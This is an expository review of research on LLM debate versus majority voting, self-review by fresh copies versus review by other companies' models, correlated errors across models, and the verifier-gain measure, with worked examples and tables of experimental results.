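A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Under this model, debate can change individual answers a lot, but the average chance of being right stays the same. In that sense, debate is as likely to spread mistakes as corrections. Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of real copies round by round and found it roughly flat.

Copies in the model count answers and ignore reasons, so a sound objection, which an attacker is supposed to supply, influences them no more than a bad one. If true arguments persuade more often than false ones, p should rise. Choi and colleagues showed how large the gain could be by locking in each copy's answer as soon as it was correct. With five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this method requires knowing the right answers. Two practical versions, which pulled the copies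 towards the previous round's majority, raised the average to about 75–76%, still below a plain vote.

### Repeats with newer models

In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues ran five copies on seven sets of questions and compared nine versions of debate with a vote over the copies' first answers. The vote used only those five answers, so it took fewer responses than any of the debates.

| Model | One answer | Best debate | Majority vote |
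|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's vote led on average because of its results on GSM8K and arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the best overall debate scored 76%. On the other five sets taken together, that debate was about 1.3 points ahead of the vote. With Llama, the vote led on those five sets as well. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and 94.0% with the best debate.

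*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tests 23 small models and compares a three-round debate among three copies with a vote over nine answers, which uses the same budget. Debate beat a single answer but did about as well as the vote. Even so, teams of identical copies overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse. In a further test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds.

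*Statistical Scouting* reports slightly better results for debate. Debate beat voting by a small margin on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with self-critique rather than with voting. Copies of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters either exchanged reasoning or revised their answers alone. Debate was no more accurate in any configuration and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst cases, copies adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time, and other copies' reasoning unsettled 70% of initially correct answers. None of the copies had an assigned role, so one designated as an opponent might have resisted the majority better.

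All these repeats used small or openly available models, so they don't show how debate and voting would compare on the strongest current models, which make fewer careless mistakes for a vote to cancel out.

### Work with no answer to count

Voting needs answers that a program can match. Two correct versions of the working-days function might not share a single line, and two good reports on the same subject will never be identical. Long work also has more places for errors. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with ten elements, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, only 35% of such documents are right throughout. The best available version may combine parts of several drafts. People most often give this kind of work to an attacker, and the comparisons with voting don't settle whether the attacker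 helps with it.

Other kinds of agreement can replace a vote. Freeman and colleagues had GPT-5 write a project plan repeatedly until it judged two successive versions similar enough, then kept the last one. The same model chose this version over the first draft in 75 of 100 trials. But agreement between drafts shows only that the model is consistent, and consistent drafts can still be wrong. GPT-5 was also judging its own work.

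Choi and colleagues tried debate on summaries of news articles. They scored the best copy in each round with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The best single copy scored 0.276, and the best copy after three rounds of debate scored 0.283. Debate seems to have added little, although a summary can share most of its words with the human-written one and still get an important fact wrong.

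### The order to attack on its own

To isolate the effect of telling a model to attack, an experimenter could collect four reviews of each draft, all by the same model. The author and a fresh copy would each review the draft twice, once after a neutral request and once after an order to attack. Comparing the reviews would show whether the model finds more errors when ordered to attack, and whether the order helps a copy more than it helps the author. No experiment seems to have included all four reviews.

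Song compared a single self-review with a review in a fresh session and found no reliable difference. This is the closest test of moving an instruction from the author to a copy, but the session wasn't the only difference, because the author could also see the original request. Both reviewers had the same instructions, so the comparison didn't test the effect of more hostile instructions.

Liang and colleagues had copies of a model debate under instructions that called for different amounts of disagreement. Translations were better when the prompt encouraged some disagreement, but telling the copies to disagree on every point, which they did 98.8% of the time, did not give the best results. Liang and colleagues suspect that the copies then argued to win. The test covered one kind of translation with an old model, but it suggests that the wording of the instruction matters.

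Yang and colleagues compared a team of copies with assigned roles to a team without them. In the standard team, one copy planned a solution, a second carried it out, and a third reviewed it and decided whether to submit the answer. The comparison team had the same model, order of turns and number of calls, but all three copies received the same generic prompt. An evaluator with access to the correct answer marked each submission and gave a hint if it was wrong.

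The reviewer often sent work back before the team had submitted anything, but its criticism didn't improve the first submission. Gemma 4's first submissions were equally accurate with and without roles, and gpt-oss-120b's were 5 points more accurate without them.

After a wrong first answer, the team with roles did worse. Gemma 4 recovered in 22.2% of these cases with roles and in 60.9% without them. In later cycles where the rules allowed approval, its reviewer refused 75% of the time, while the third copy in the other team refused 4% of the time. The team with roles therefore submitted fewer answers and received fewer hints. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted every answer whatever the reviewer decided, recovery on a set of 400 problems rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The reviewer's veto seems to have lowered recovery more than its criticism did. A developer with a reliable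 outside test should therefore not let an attacker block access to it.

This experiment doesn't isolate the attack either, because the planner and the second copy lost their instructions along with the reviewer. *Adversarial Review* (2026), a blog post about a paper from Cornell and Stanford, has a similar problem. It describes three agents whose protocol forces them to disagree, and they outperformed a team of five on three benchmarks. The gain clearly didn't come from having more agents, but the two protocols may differ in many ways besides the amount of disagreement.

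In a pilot reported in *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate reviewing roles but told none of them to attack. The first copy reviewed three pieces of work and reported 15 errors. A second copy, the verifier, read each report with its reasoning and had to confirm or reject it, and a third made the final decision. Both accepted all 15 reports, so the F1 score stayed at 32.9%. That score implies that only about 5 of the reports matched a planted error, though some of the others may have described real faults. Song attributes the result to the verifier seeing the first copy's conclusions. That is plausible, but the pilot didn't test a verifier that hadn't seen them, or one told to attack the reports.

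*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), which reports Song's other test, found that longer exchanges between the copies did not help. The test used the same 30 pieces of work as the earlier experiment, and in some versions the reviewer asked questions and a copy acting as the author replied. A single review had an F1 of 37.6%, while the versions with further rounds scored between 26.3% and 30.3%. False reports rose by 62%. Song's later paper cites this result but does not rely on it.

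An attacker told only to object will sometimes object to sound work. According to *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026), repeated revision makes drafts worse partly because hostile prompts lead models to invent problems, and the models then almost never decline to make changes. A badly designed prompt can guarantee false objections. For example, one of the revised methods in Freeman and colleagues' study demands exactly three flaws, however many the draft has. False objections are a good reason not to let the attacker decide what happens to the draft, but its true objections are still useful. Someone can check each objection before the author acts on it, although Song's verifier shows that another copy may simply agree. *Autoreason* instead has fresh copies rank the unchanged draft, the attacker's revision and a mixture of the two, without knowing which is which. An invented flaw then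 does harm only if it leads to a version that these copies prefer.

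## Why a different model may catch what a copy misses

A copy of the authoring model that reviews the work in a fresh session doesn't see the conversation in which the author made a mistake, but it still has the same weights. If the mistake came from something the model learned in training, the copy may well accept it. Researchers call this shared or correlated error.

The working-days function uses `weekday()`, but Python also has `isoweekday()`, which numbers Monday as 1 and Saturday as 6. The test for days below 6 would be right with `isoweekday()`. A model that regularly confuses the two could write the bug, and a fresh copy with the same confusion would approve it. A model from another developer may have learned the difference.

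### Random slips and repeated mistakes

Models choose tokens partly at random, so some mistakes appear in one attempt and not in the next. A second attempt by the same model will often expose these mistakes because the two answers differ, but it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes that a model repeats from mistakes that vary between attempts. The researchers took a model's most likely answer to each question, drew 15 more at random, and counted a wrong answer as a repeated mistake only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama series on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer varying mistakes than smaller models, but about as many repeated mistakes, or slightly more. Repeated mistakes therefore make up a larger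 share of the errors that larger models make.

Repeated mistakes were also harder for a model to recognise. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether its own answers to the science questions were true, its AUROC was 0.76 for mistakes that varied and 0.63 for repeated ones. That is still better than guessing, so a copy's review of repeated mistakes has some value.

Tan and colleagues then trained a small classifier to detect repeated mistakes from a model's activations as it read an answer. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, using only that model's activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model's activations raised it to 0.836 with Qwen2.5-3B, 0.845 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best result was 0.869. A second model from another series helped slightly more than one from the same series, but the second model's size mattered more.

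Some mistakes recur even when different people write the prompts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 people collected for a university course, with 50 attempts per question. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, everyone who ran the question got a confidently wrong result, meaning that at least 80% of the attempts agreed and at most 30% were right.

Some of these mistakes seem to come from the order of the answer options rather than gaps in knowledge. When Ding shuffled the options in a small sample of 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%. A developer could expose such mistakes by rearranging the question, without using a different model.

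### Reviewing known mistakes

A more direct test is to give several models the same wrong answers and see which ones each accepts. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model reviewed the answers in a fresh context and was not told who had written them, so neither the record of how an answer was produced nor a stated author could explain the results.

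All six models accepted their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was in general and how convincing each author's mistakes were, the odds ratios for this effect ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a reviewer accepts half of other models' mistakes, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%.

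The adjustment may not fully account for how hard each question is for each model, and Roytburg and colleagues showed that this can look like favouritism. But the cause matters less to someone choosing a reviewer, because a copy would find the same questions hard.

When the models answered the questions again without seeing their original wrong answers, they repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases, so anchoring on the earlier answer can't explain those repeats.

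### From acceptance rates to verifier gain

The damage from shared error depends on how many wrong answers the reviewer accepts. Let A be the author's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts, and p the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accepted right answers then make up At of the total, and accepted wrong answers make up (1 − A)p. The reviewer's precision, here the share of accepted answers that are right, is:

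precision = At / [At + (1 − A)p]

Verifier gain is this precision minus A. Suppose an author gets 70 of 100 answers right, and two reviewers each accept 95% of the right answers. The first, a copy of the author, accepts 80% of the wrong answers, and the second, a different model, accepts 40%.

| | Copy (p = 0.8) | Different model (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
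| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Precision | 73.5% | 84.7% |
| Verifier gain | 3.5 points | 14.7 points |

Halving the share of wrong answers a reviewer accepts roughly quadruples the gain. A reviewer that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gain of zero, however strict it is.

The gain also depends on how often the author is right. If the author were right 95% of the time, the second reviewer's gain would be only 2.8 points, and even a perfect reviewer could add no more than 5.

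A reviewer can have high accuracy and still catch no errors. If an author is right 90% of the time, a reviewer that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, but its verifier gain is zero.

### Reviews within and across model families

The largest comparison of this kind is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who introduced verifier gain. They studied 37 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks:

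- school and competition mathematics
- three kinds of generated problem, namely satisfiability, Sudoku and matrix multiplication
- everyday knowledge
- difficult science questions
- two sets of general academic questions, in science and technology and in the social sciences

The main comparison used 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. Each model reviewed its own answers, answers by other models in its family, and answers by models in other families. The reviewing prompt cast the model as a teacher and presented the work as a "Student's Answer", so even a model reviewing its own answer worked like a fresh copy reviewing someone else's.

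Gains were smallest when a model reviewed its own answers and largest when the reviewer came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more accurate reviewers overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family and slightly fewer of those from other families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers.

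Verifier gain describes a filter, but Lu and colleagues also used it to predict what happens when the author retries until the reviewer accepts an answer. They tested this on all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and verifier gain predicted the improvement better with ten attempts than with three. However, if the author makes the same mistake every time, a good reviewer can reject each attempt, but the right answer has to come from another source.

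#### How much of the difference comes from the family

Some of the gap between self-review and review across families may come from which models wrote the answers. A strong model reviewing its own answers has few mistakes to filter out. When it reviews other families, its results are averaged over many models, including very small ones that make many mistakes. Its gain could therefore be larger across families even if it accepted the same share of wrong answers. A strong model's mistakes also tend to be on hard questions, which could explain why strong models accept more of their own. Jin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because every reviewer judged the same set of wrong answers.

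Lu and colleagues' study may, however, understate the benefit of a truly different model because of how it defines a family. It counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from Alibaba, and its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Some reviews "across families" were therefore between closely related models.

#### Similar solutions and wrong approvals

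Lu and colleagues also measured how similar 12 models' solutions were, using a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and then comparing the lists. The more similar an author's solutions were to the reviewer's, the more of the author's wrong answers the reviewer accepted. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose across model families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

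A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the reviewer assigned to the author's text, gave the same overall result across model families. But neither measure separates similarity from ability. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are correct, and the few mistakes that remain may be hard for any reviewer to catch.

#### Models that already check themselves

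Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from reviewing their own answers because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A review by the same model is much like the checks it has already made, so it is less likely to catch a mistake they missed.

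Results from before and after reasoning training fit this explanation. In both Qwen series, the training made models better at solving problems but reduced the gain from reviewing their own answers, because they accepted more of their own mistakes. They became better at reviewing answers from other model families. However, counting phrases shows only that a model wrote about checking, not that it checked well. A more accurate model also has less to gain from any review.

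Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and satisfiability problems than on questions that depend on recalling facts. To check a factual answer, a reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the author. A copy has the same gaps, and a different model helps only if it happens to have the missing knowledge.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers by 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

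Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

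These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the share of an author's mistakes that another model would repeat. Suppose an author gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model also gets 20 of those wrong, giving the same wrong answer to 12. The models agree on 60% of their shared failures, but the second repeats only 12% of the author's mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the mistakes that Qwen2.5-14B made repeatedly. However, Llama was much larger, and it may have got other questions in that set wrong in a different or less consistent way.

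*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why using other models is promising but difficult. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but often a model that could have corrected the mistake was outvoted. An attacker could do better than a lone dissenting vote if it gave a reason that someone could check.

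#### Strong models and weak ones

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. One common measure of similarity removes this chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

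If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gave to every option. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

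Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers without access to the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

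Newer models also share errors, even when they come from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. They shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The average correlation between strong models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

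But a useful reviewer has to be good at the task as well as differ from the author, so a low correlation does not make the small model a better reviewer. The small models were right only about 66% of the time. These figures allow an estimate of how a second judge would review 100 verdicts by a strong model, 8 of them wrong. Another strong model would disagree with about 3 of the wrong verdicts and 3 of the right ones. A small model would disagree with about 4 of the wrong verdicts, but also with about 30 of the right ones.

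#### Errors that may not be blind spots

Some apparent shared errors come from the test itself. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. All four models missed the same six questions. On one of these, every model chose D when the official answer was B, so the official answer may be wrong. Faulty official answers would make strong models' errors look more alike, because strong models make few real mistakes.

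In forecasting, too, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between people. Some of this correlation is expected, because sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. That is true of people as well, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the human figures come from other research and may not be directly comparable.

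### Models reviewing their own reasoning about audio

A model's familiarity with its own way of reasoning could also help it as a reviewer. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about speech, music and other sounds. Six models wrote step-by-step answers, and the researchers used two other models and human checks to mark which steps were wrong. A typical mistake was describing a sound that was not in the recording. The benchmark has 3,872 answers with 23,497 steps, and 41% of the steps are wrong.

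The six models then reviewed the steps. Four did worse on their own reasoning than on other models' reasoning: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1. Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B did better on their own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these two may have benefited from familiarity with their own style.

Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the best reviewers of the six overall, had the largest drops. Shared error could explain this, but these models may also have made subtler mistakes that any reviewer would find hard to catch. Comparing a model's score on its own work with its score on other work can't separate the two explanations. Comparing different reviewers' scores on the same model's reasoning would be more informative.

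### The case for a fresh copy

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, argues that the important step is to separate the contexts, not the models. On this view, a fresh copy is enough to avoid anchoring, so a developer doesn't have to set up and pay for a second company's model.

Brilliant's mathematics shows that the strength of an approval as evidence depends heavily on the reviewer's errors. In the notation used above, an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/p. Brilliant measures this evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. An approval from the hypothetical copy above, with t = 0.95 and p = 0.8, provides about 0.25 bits, while one from the different model provides 1.25. An approval from a reviewer that accepts 99% of wrong answers provides at most 0.014 bits.

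Additional reviews may not add much evidence either. Brilliant considers reviewers whose verdicts reveal nothing about correctness beyond the draft and their shared blind spots. Under that assumption, any number of approvals can provide no more information than knowing the blind spots would. Ten copies that share the confusion about `weekday()` could all approve the function without making it any more likely to be right. The assumption fails if a reviewer runs the code, because the result comes from outside the model.

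According to Brilliant, a fresh context should reduce the overlap in errors, but identical weights leave some of it in place. The evidence for the benefit is informal. Brilliant reports that fresh sessions found flaws in manuscripts that a long session had declared ready, and that this could happen repeatedly. The fresh context may be the reason, but a reviewer asked to criticise a manuscript will usually find something to object to.

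Khullar and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for a fresh copy, because GPT-5 in a fresh context was as good at rating its own patches as Claude Sonnet 4 was. Song also found no significant difference in F1 between a fresh session and a strong model from another company, although the two caught partly different errors.

A copy can also have advantages that don't depend on its weights. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a reviewer can concentrate on one claim at a time and compare several attempts to see where they disagree. Jin and colleagues tried a version of this with their image models. When an accepted answer conflicted with a second attempt, they had the model look for the visual detail that would decide between the two, without telling it what either answer was. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong approvals and 12.1% of the right ones. The same weights could therefore catch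 some mistakes that an ordinary review had missed, but they also rejected a considerable number of right answers.

Some of the apparent benefit of using a different model may come from using a better one. In *PROVE* (2026), a method for detecting false answers about medical images, the AUROC was 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 when checking its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 when checking theirs. For an author as strong as GPT-5.4, a weaker model from another company could be a worse reviewer than a fresh copy of the author.

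The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that a fresh copy is enough. A copy works best when the mistake came from the original conversation or from chance. A developer can get some idea of whether it did by running the same task in several fresh sessions. If only one version of the working-days function counts Saturdays, a copy has a good chance of noticing the bug, but if every version does, the developer has more reason to try another capable model.

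## Measured reviews by a second model

Two experiments from 2026 compare review by another company's model with review by a fresh copy of the authoring model. In one, the reviewer rewrote programs, and hidden tests measured whether the rewritten programs worked. In the other, the reviewer listed errors in programs and documents.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in every pairing

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each drafted a solution to every problem, then reviewed both models' drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but not the conversation that produced the draft, so a model reviewing its own work had no record of writing it.

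The reviewer could not run the code. It was instructed to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, and then to write a final program, either the draft unchanged or an improved version. The tests scored whatever the reviewer wrote, so the author could not accept or reject the changes.

| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per problem |
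|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |

On GPT-5.5's drafts, Claude repaired 79% of the failing programs and broke 6% of the working ones, while GPT-5.5 repaired 64% and broke 7%. On Claude's drafts, both reviewers repaired 3 of the 10 failing programs, but GPT-5.5 broke 12% of the working ones and Claude broke 3%. Even if GPT-5.5 had repaired all 10 failures, it would still have broken more programs than it repaired.

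To test these differences, Xiang and colleagues counted only the problems on which two conditions disagreed. They then calculated the probability of a split at least that uneven if neither condition were better (the p-value), and adjusted it for the number of comparisons. Four differences remained significant at the usual threshold of 0.05:

- GPT-5.5's drafts improved after Claude's review (adjusted p = 0.001).
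- GPT-5.5's drafts also improved after GPT-5.5's review (0.022).
- Claude's drafts got worse after GPT-5.5's review (0.046).
- Claude's drafts did better after Claude's review than after GPT-5.5's (0.032).

The difference between the two mixed orders, 104 passes with Claude reviewing and 96 with GPT-5.5 reviewing, was not significant even before the adjustment.

The comparison most relevant to a developer choosing between a copy and another model is between the two reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts. After Claude's review 104 programs worked, compared with 98 after the copy's, but the published tests do not cover this difference. By the same method, a lead of six reaches the threshold only if the copy's review never succeeded where Claude's failed. One such problem would make the split 7 to 1 and the p-value 0.07. There was probably at least one, because Claude's review left 12 programs failing,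 including 5 that had worked before. So the experiment gives good evidence that reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts helped, but only weak evidence that Claude reviewed them better than a copy did.

### A review or a second solution

The final scores depended more on the reviewer than on the author. Whichever model wrote the draft, 83–84% of the programs passed when GPT-5.5 wrote the final version, and 90–91% passed when Claude did. This is roughly what would happen if the reviewers often replaced the draft with their own solution.

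Claude was also the better programmer, which may explain its success with GPT-5.5's drafts. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, in which the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code. The experiment tested only one pair of models, so it can't show whether a different model of equal strength would have helped as much. A developer who could choose which model wrote the code would also have done better using Claude without a review. Claude alone passed 106 problems at about $0.23 each, while Claude reviewing GPT-5.5 passed 104 at almost twice the cost.

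GPT-5.5's gain from reviewing its own drafts could come partly from the extra time. It spent an average of 38.5 seconds on a draft, compared with 86.2 for Claude, and the review brought its total to 67.9 seconds. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done much of its checking while writing. They did not have GPT-5.5 try again without seeing its draft, which would have shown how much reading the draft contributed.

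Some of the fixes also had nothing to do with programming. In one, Claude removed formatting marks that surrounded a solution and had kept the test program from reading it. Chen, Qu and Wang found the same kind of gain in self-critique. Xiang and colleagues give this fix as one of a few examples and don't say how many of the 26 fixes were like it.

### How a review breaks working code

In one of the 13 regressions, the task was to find the median of a moving window of numbers. Claude's draft kept the numbers in a sorted list and passed the tests. GPT-5.5 rewrote it with a different data structure, and the new version failed. GPT-5.5 also broke one of its own programs by deleting a check for an edge case, and Claude broke one of its own by changing how the program handled a boundary.

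Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude repairs one detail and keeps the rest. They did not count rewrites, though, and elsewhere the paper describes their example of a Claude repair as a draft that GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed.

The instructions probably made regressions more likely. The reviewer had to write a whole program every time, with no earlier step for deciding whether the draft needed changes. It was also told to look for inefficiencies, which gave it a reason to rewrite working code. Xiang and colleagues propose asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene, and to keep the author's structure when in doubt.

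Models also object to correct code when they only have to judge it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of prompt. The models often concluded that correct code did not meet its requirements, and more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

Current models still have this problem. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models judge 2,180 implementations of requests from real Python projects, without telling them who wrote each one. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The reviewers included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, and each judged its own work as well as the others'.

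The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. This fits the damage GPT-5.5 did to Claude's drafts, although the models and tasks were different. Every reviewer's acceptance rate for correct code was at most 15 percentage points higher than its rate for wrong code. In the earlier example of verifier gain, the copy had a gap of this size and gained only 3.5 points.

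These were hard cases for a reviewer. The authoring models could run their own tests and had submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so the easiest bugs were probably gone. A reviewer may do better on drafts that the author hasn't tested. But a second agent is often brought in when the author reports that the work is done, and at that stage no model from any company was a reliable judge.

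A false objection does harm only if someone acts on it. Cuadron and Gupta also told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random that correct work had failed verification, then let them repair it. About 98% of these unnecessary repairs left the work passing. In this test, the authoring model made the changes and could run the code, whereas in Xiang and colleagues' experiment the reviewer made the changes without running anything. The false message also didn't identify a particular bug, and a detailed, convincing objection might do more damage.

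### Song's comparison of four reviewers

Song reused the 30 pieces of work from the Cross-Context Review experiment, which contained 150 planted errors, and had them reviewed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed every piece three times with only the work and three times with the original request as well. Together with the earlier Claude reviews, this made 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 of the new sessions because they crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output.

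The table gives the average F1 scores for reviews in fresh sessions.

| Reviewer | Work only | Work and original request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

None of the other companies' models differed significantly from Claude reviewing only the work. With 30 pieces of work, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, so the result does not show that the reviewers were equally good.

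The results differed by type of work, which the averages don't show. On code, Claude had a higher F1 than every other company's model, but on technical documents those models all did better, scoring between 30.1% and 42.1% against Claude's 24.5%. GPT-5.4 also caught more contradictions, finding 53% when it had the request, compared with Claude's 37% without it. Song suggests that Claude may benefit from sharing the author's understanding of the code, while a different model brings different expectations to a document. Neither explanation has been tested.

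Withholding the request raised the scores of the two Gemini models by 2.2 and 3.0 points and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged. Song proposes that a reviewer with a list of requirements may check the work against the list and overlook other flaws. But the differences are small, and Song did not test them for significance. They also depend on how the failed sessions are scored, since eight of the fourteen were reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash without the request. If every failed session scores zero, the gain for that model falls from 3.0 points to 0.9. The result gives little reason to hide the requirements from a reviewer.

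### Two reviews of the same work

Although their F1 scores were similar, the models found partly different errors. In the first run, where they saw only the work, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference was significant after correction, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0 points.

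Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where no session had failed, they found 76 of 145 errors (52.4%) and the mixed pair found 82 (56.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding these errors, rather than from combining two different models. Separating these explanations would require reviewers from different companies that find equally many errors on their own.

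The size of the gain also depends on the run. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best of them. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude sessions found 30.0–42.7%. The mixed pairs always did better, but the combinations reuse the same few runs, so they aren't separate repeats of the experiment.

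Even the mixed pair had many errors in common. If the two models had found errors independently at the rates in the first run, together they would have found:

1 − (1 − 56/150) × (1 − 64/150) ≈ 64%

The first two reviewers together found 56.7% of the errors. Some errors are easy for every reviewer, and others are hard for all of them. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

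A second reviewer also makes false reports. Other companies' models made 1,995 reports that matched no planted error, and a keyword search attributed 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that a tool or feature in the work did not exist. A model trained before a product came out could easily make this mistake.

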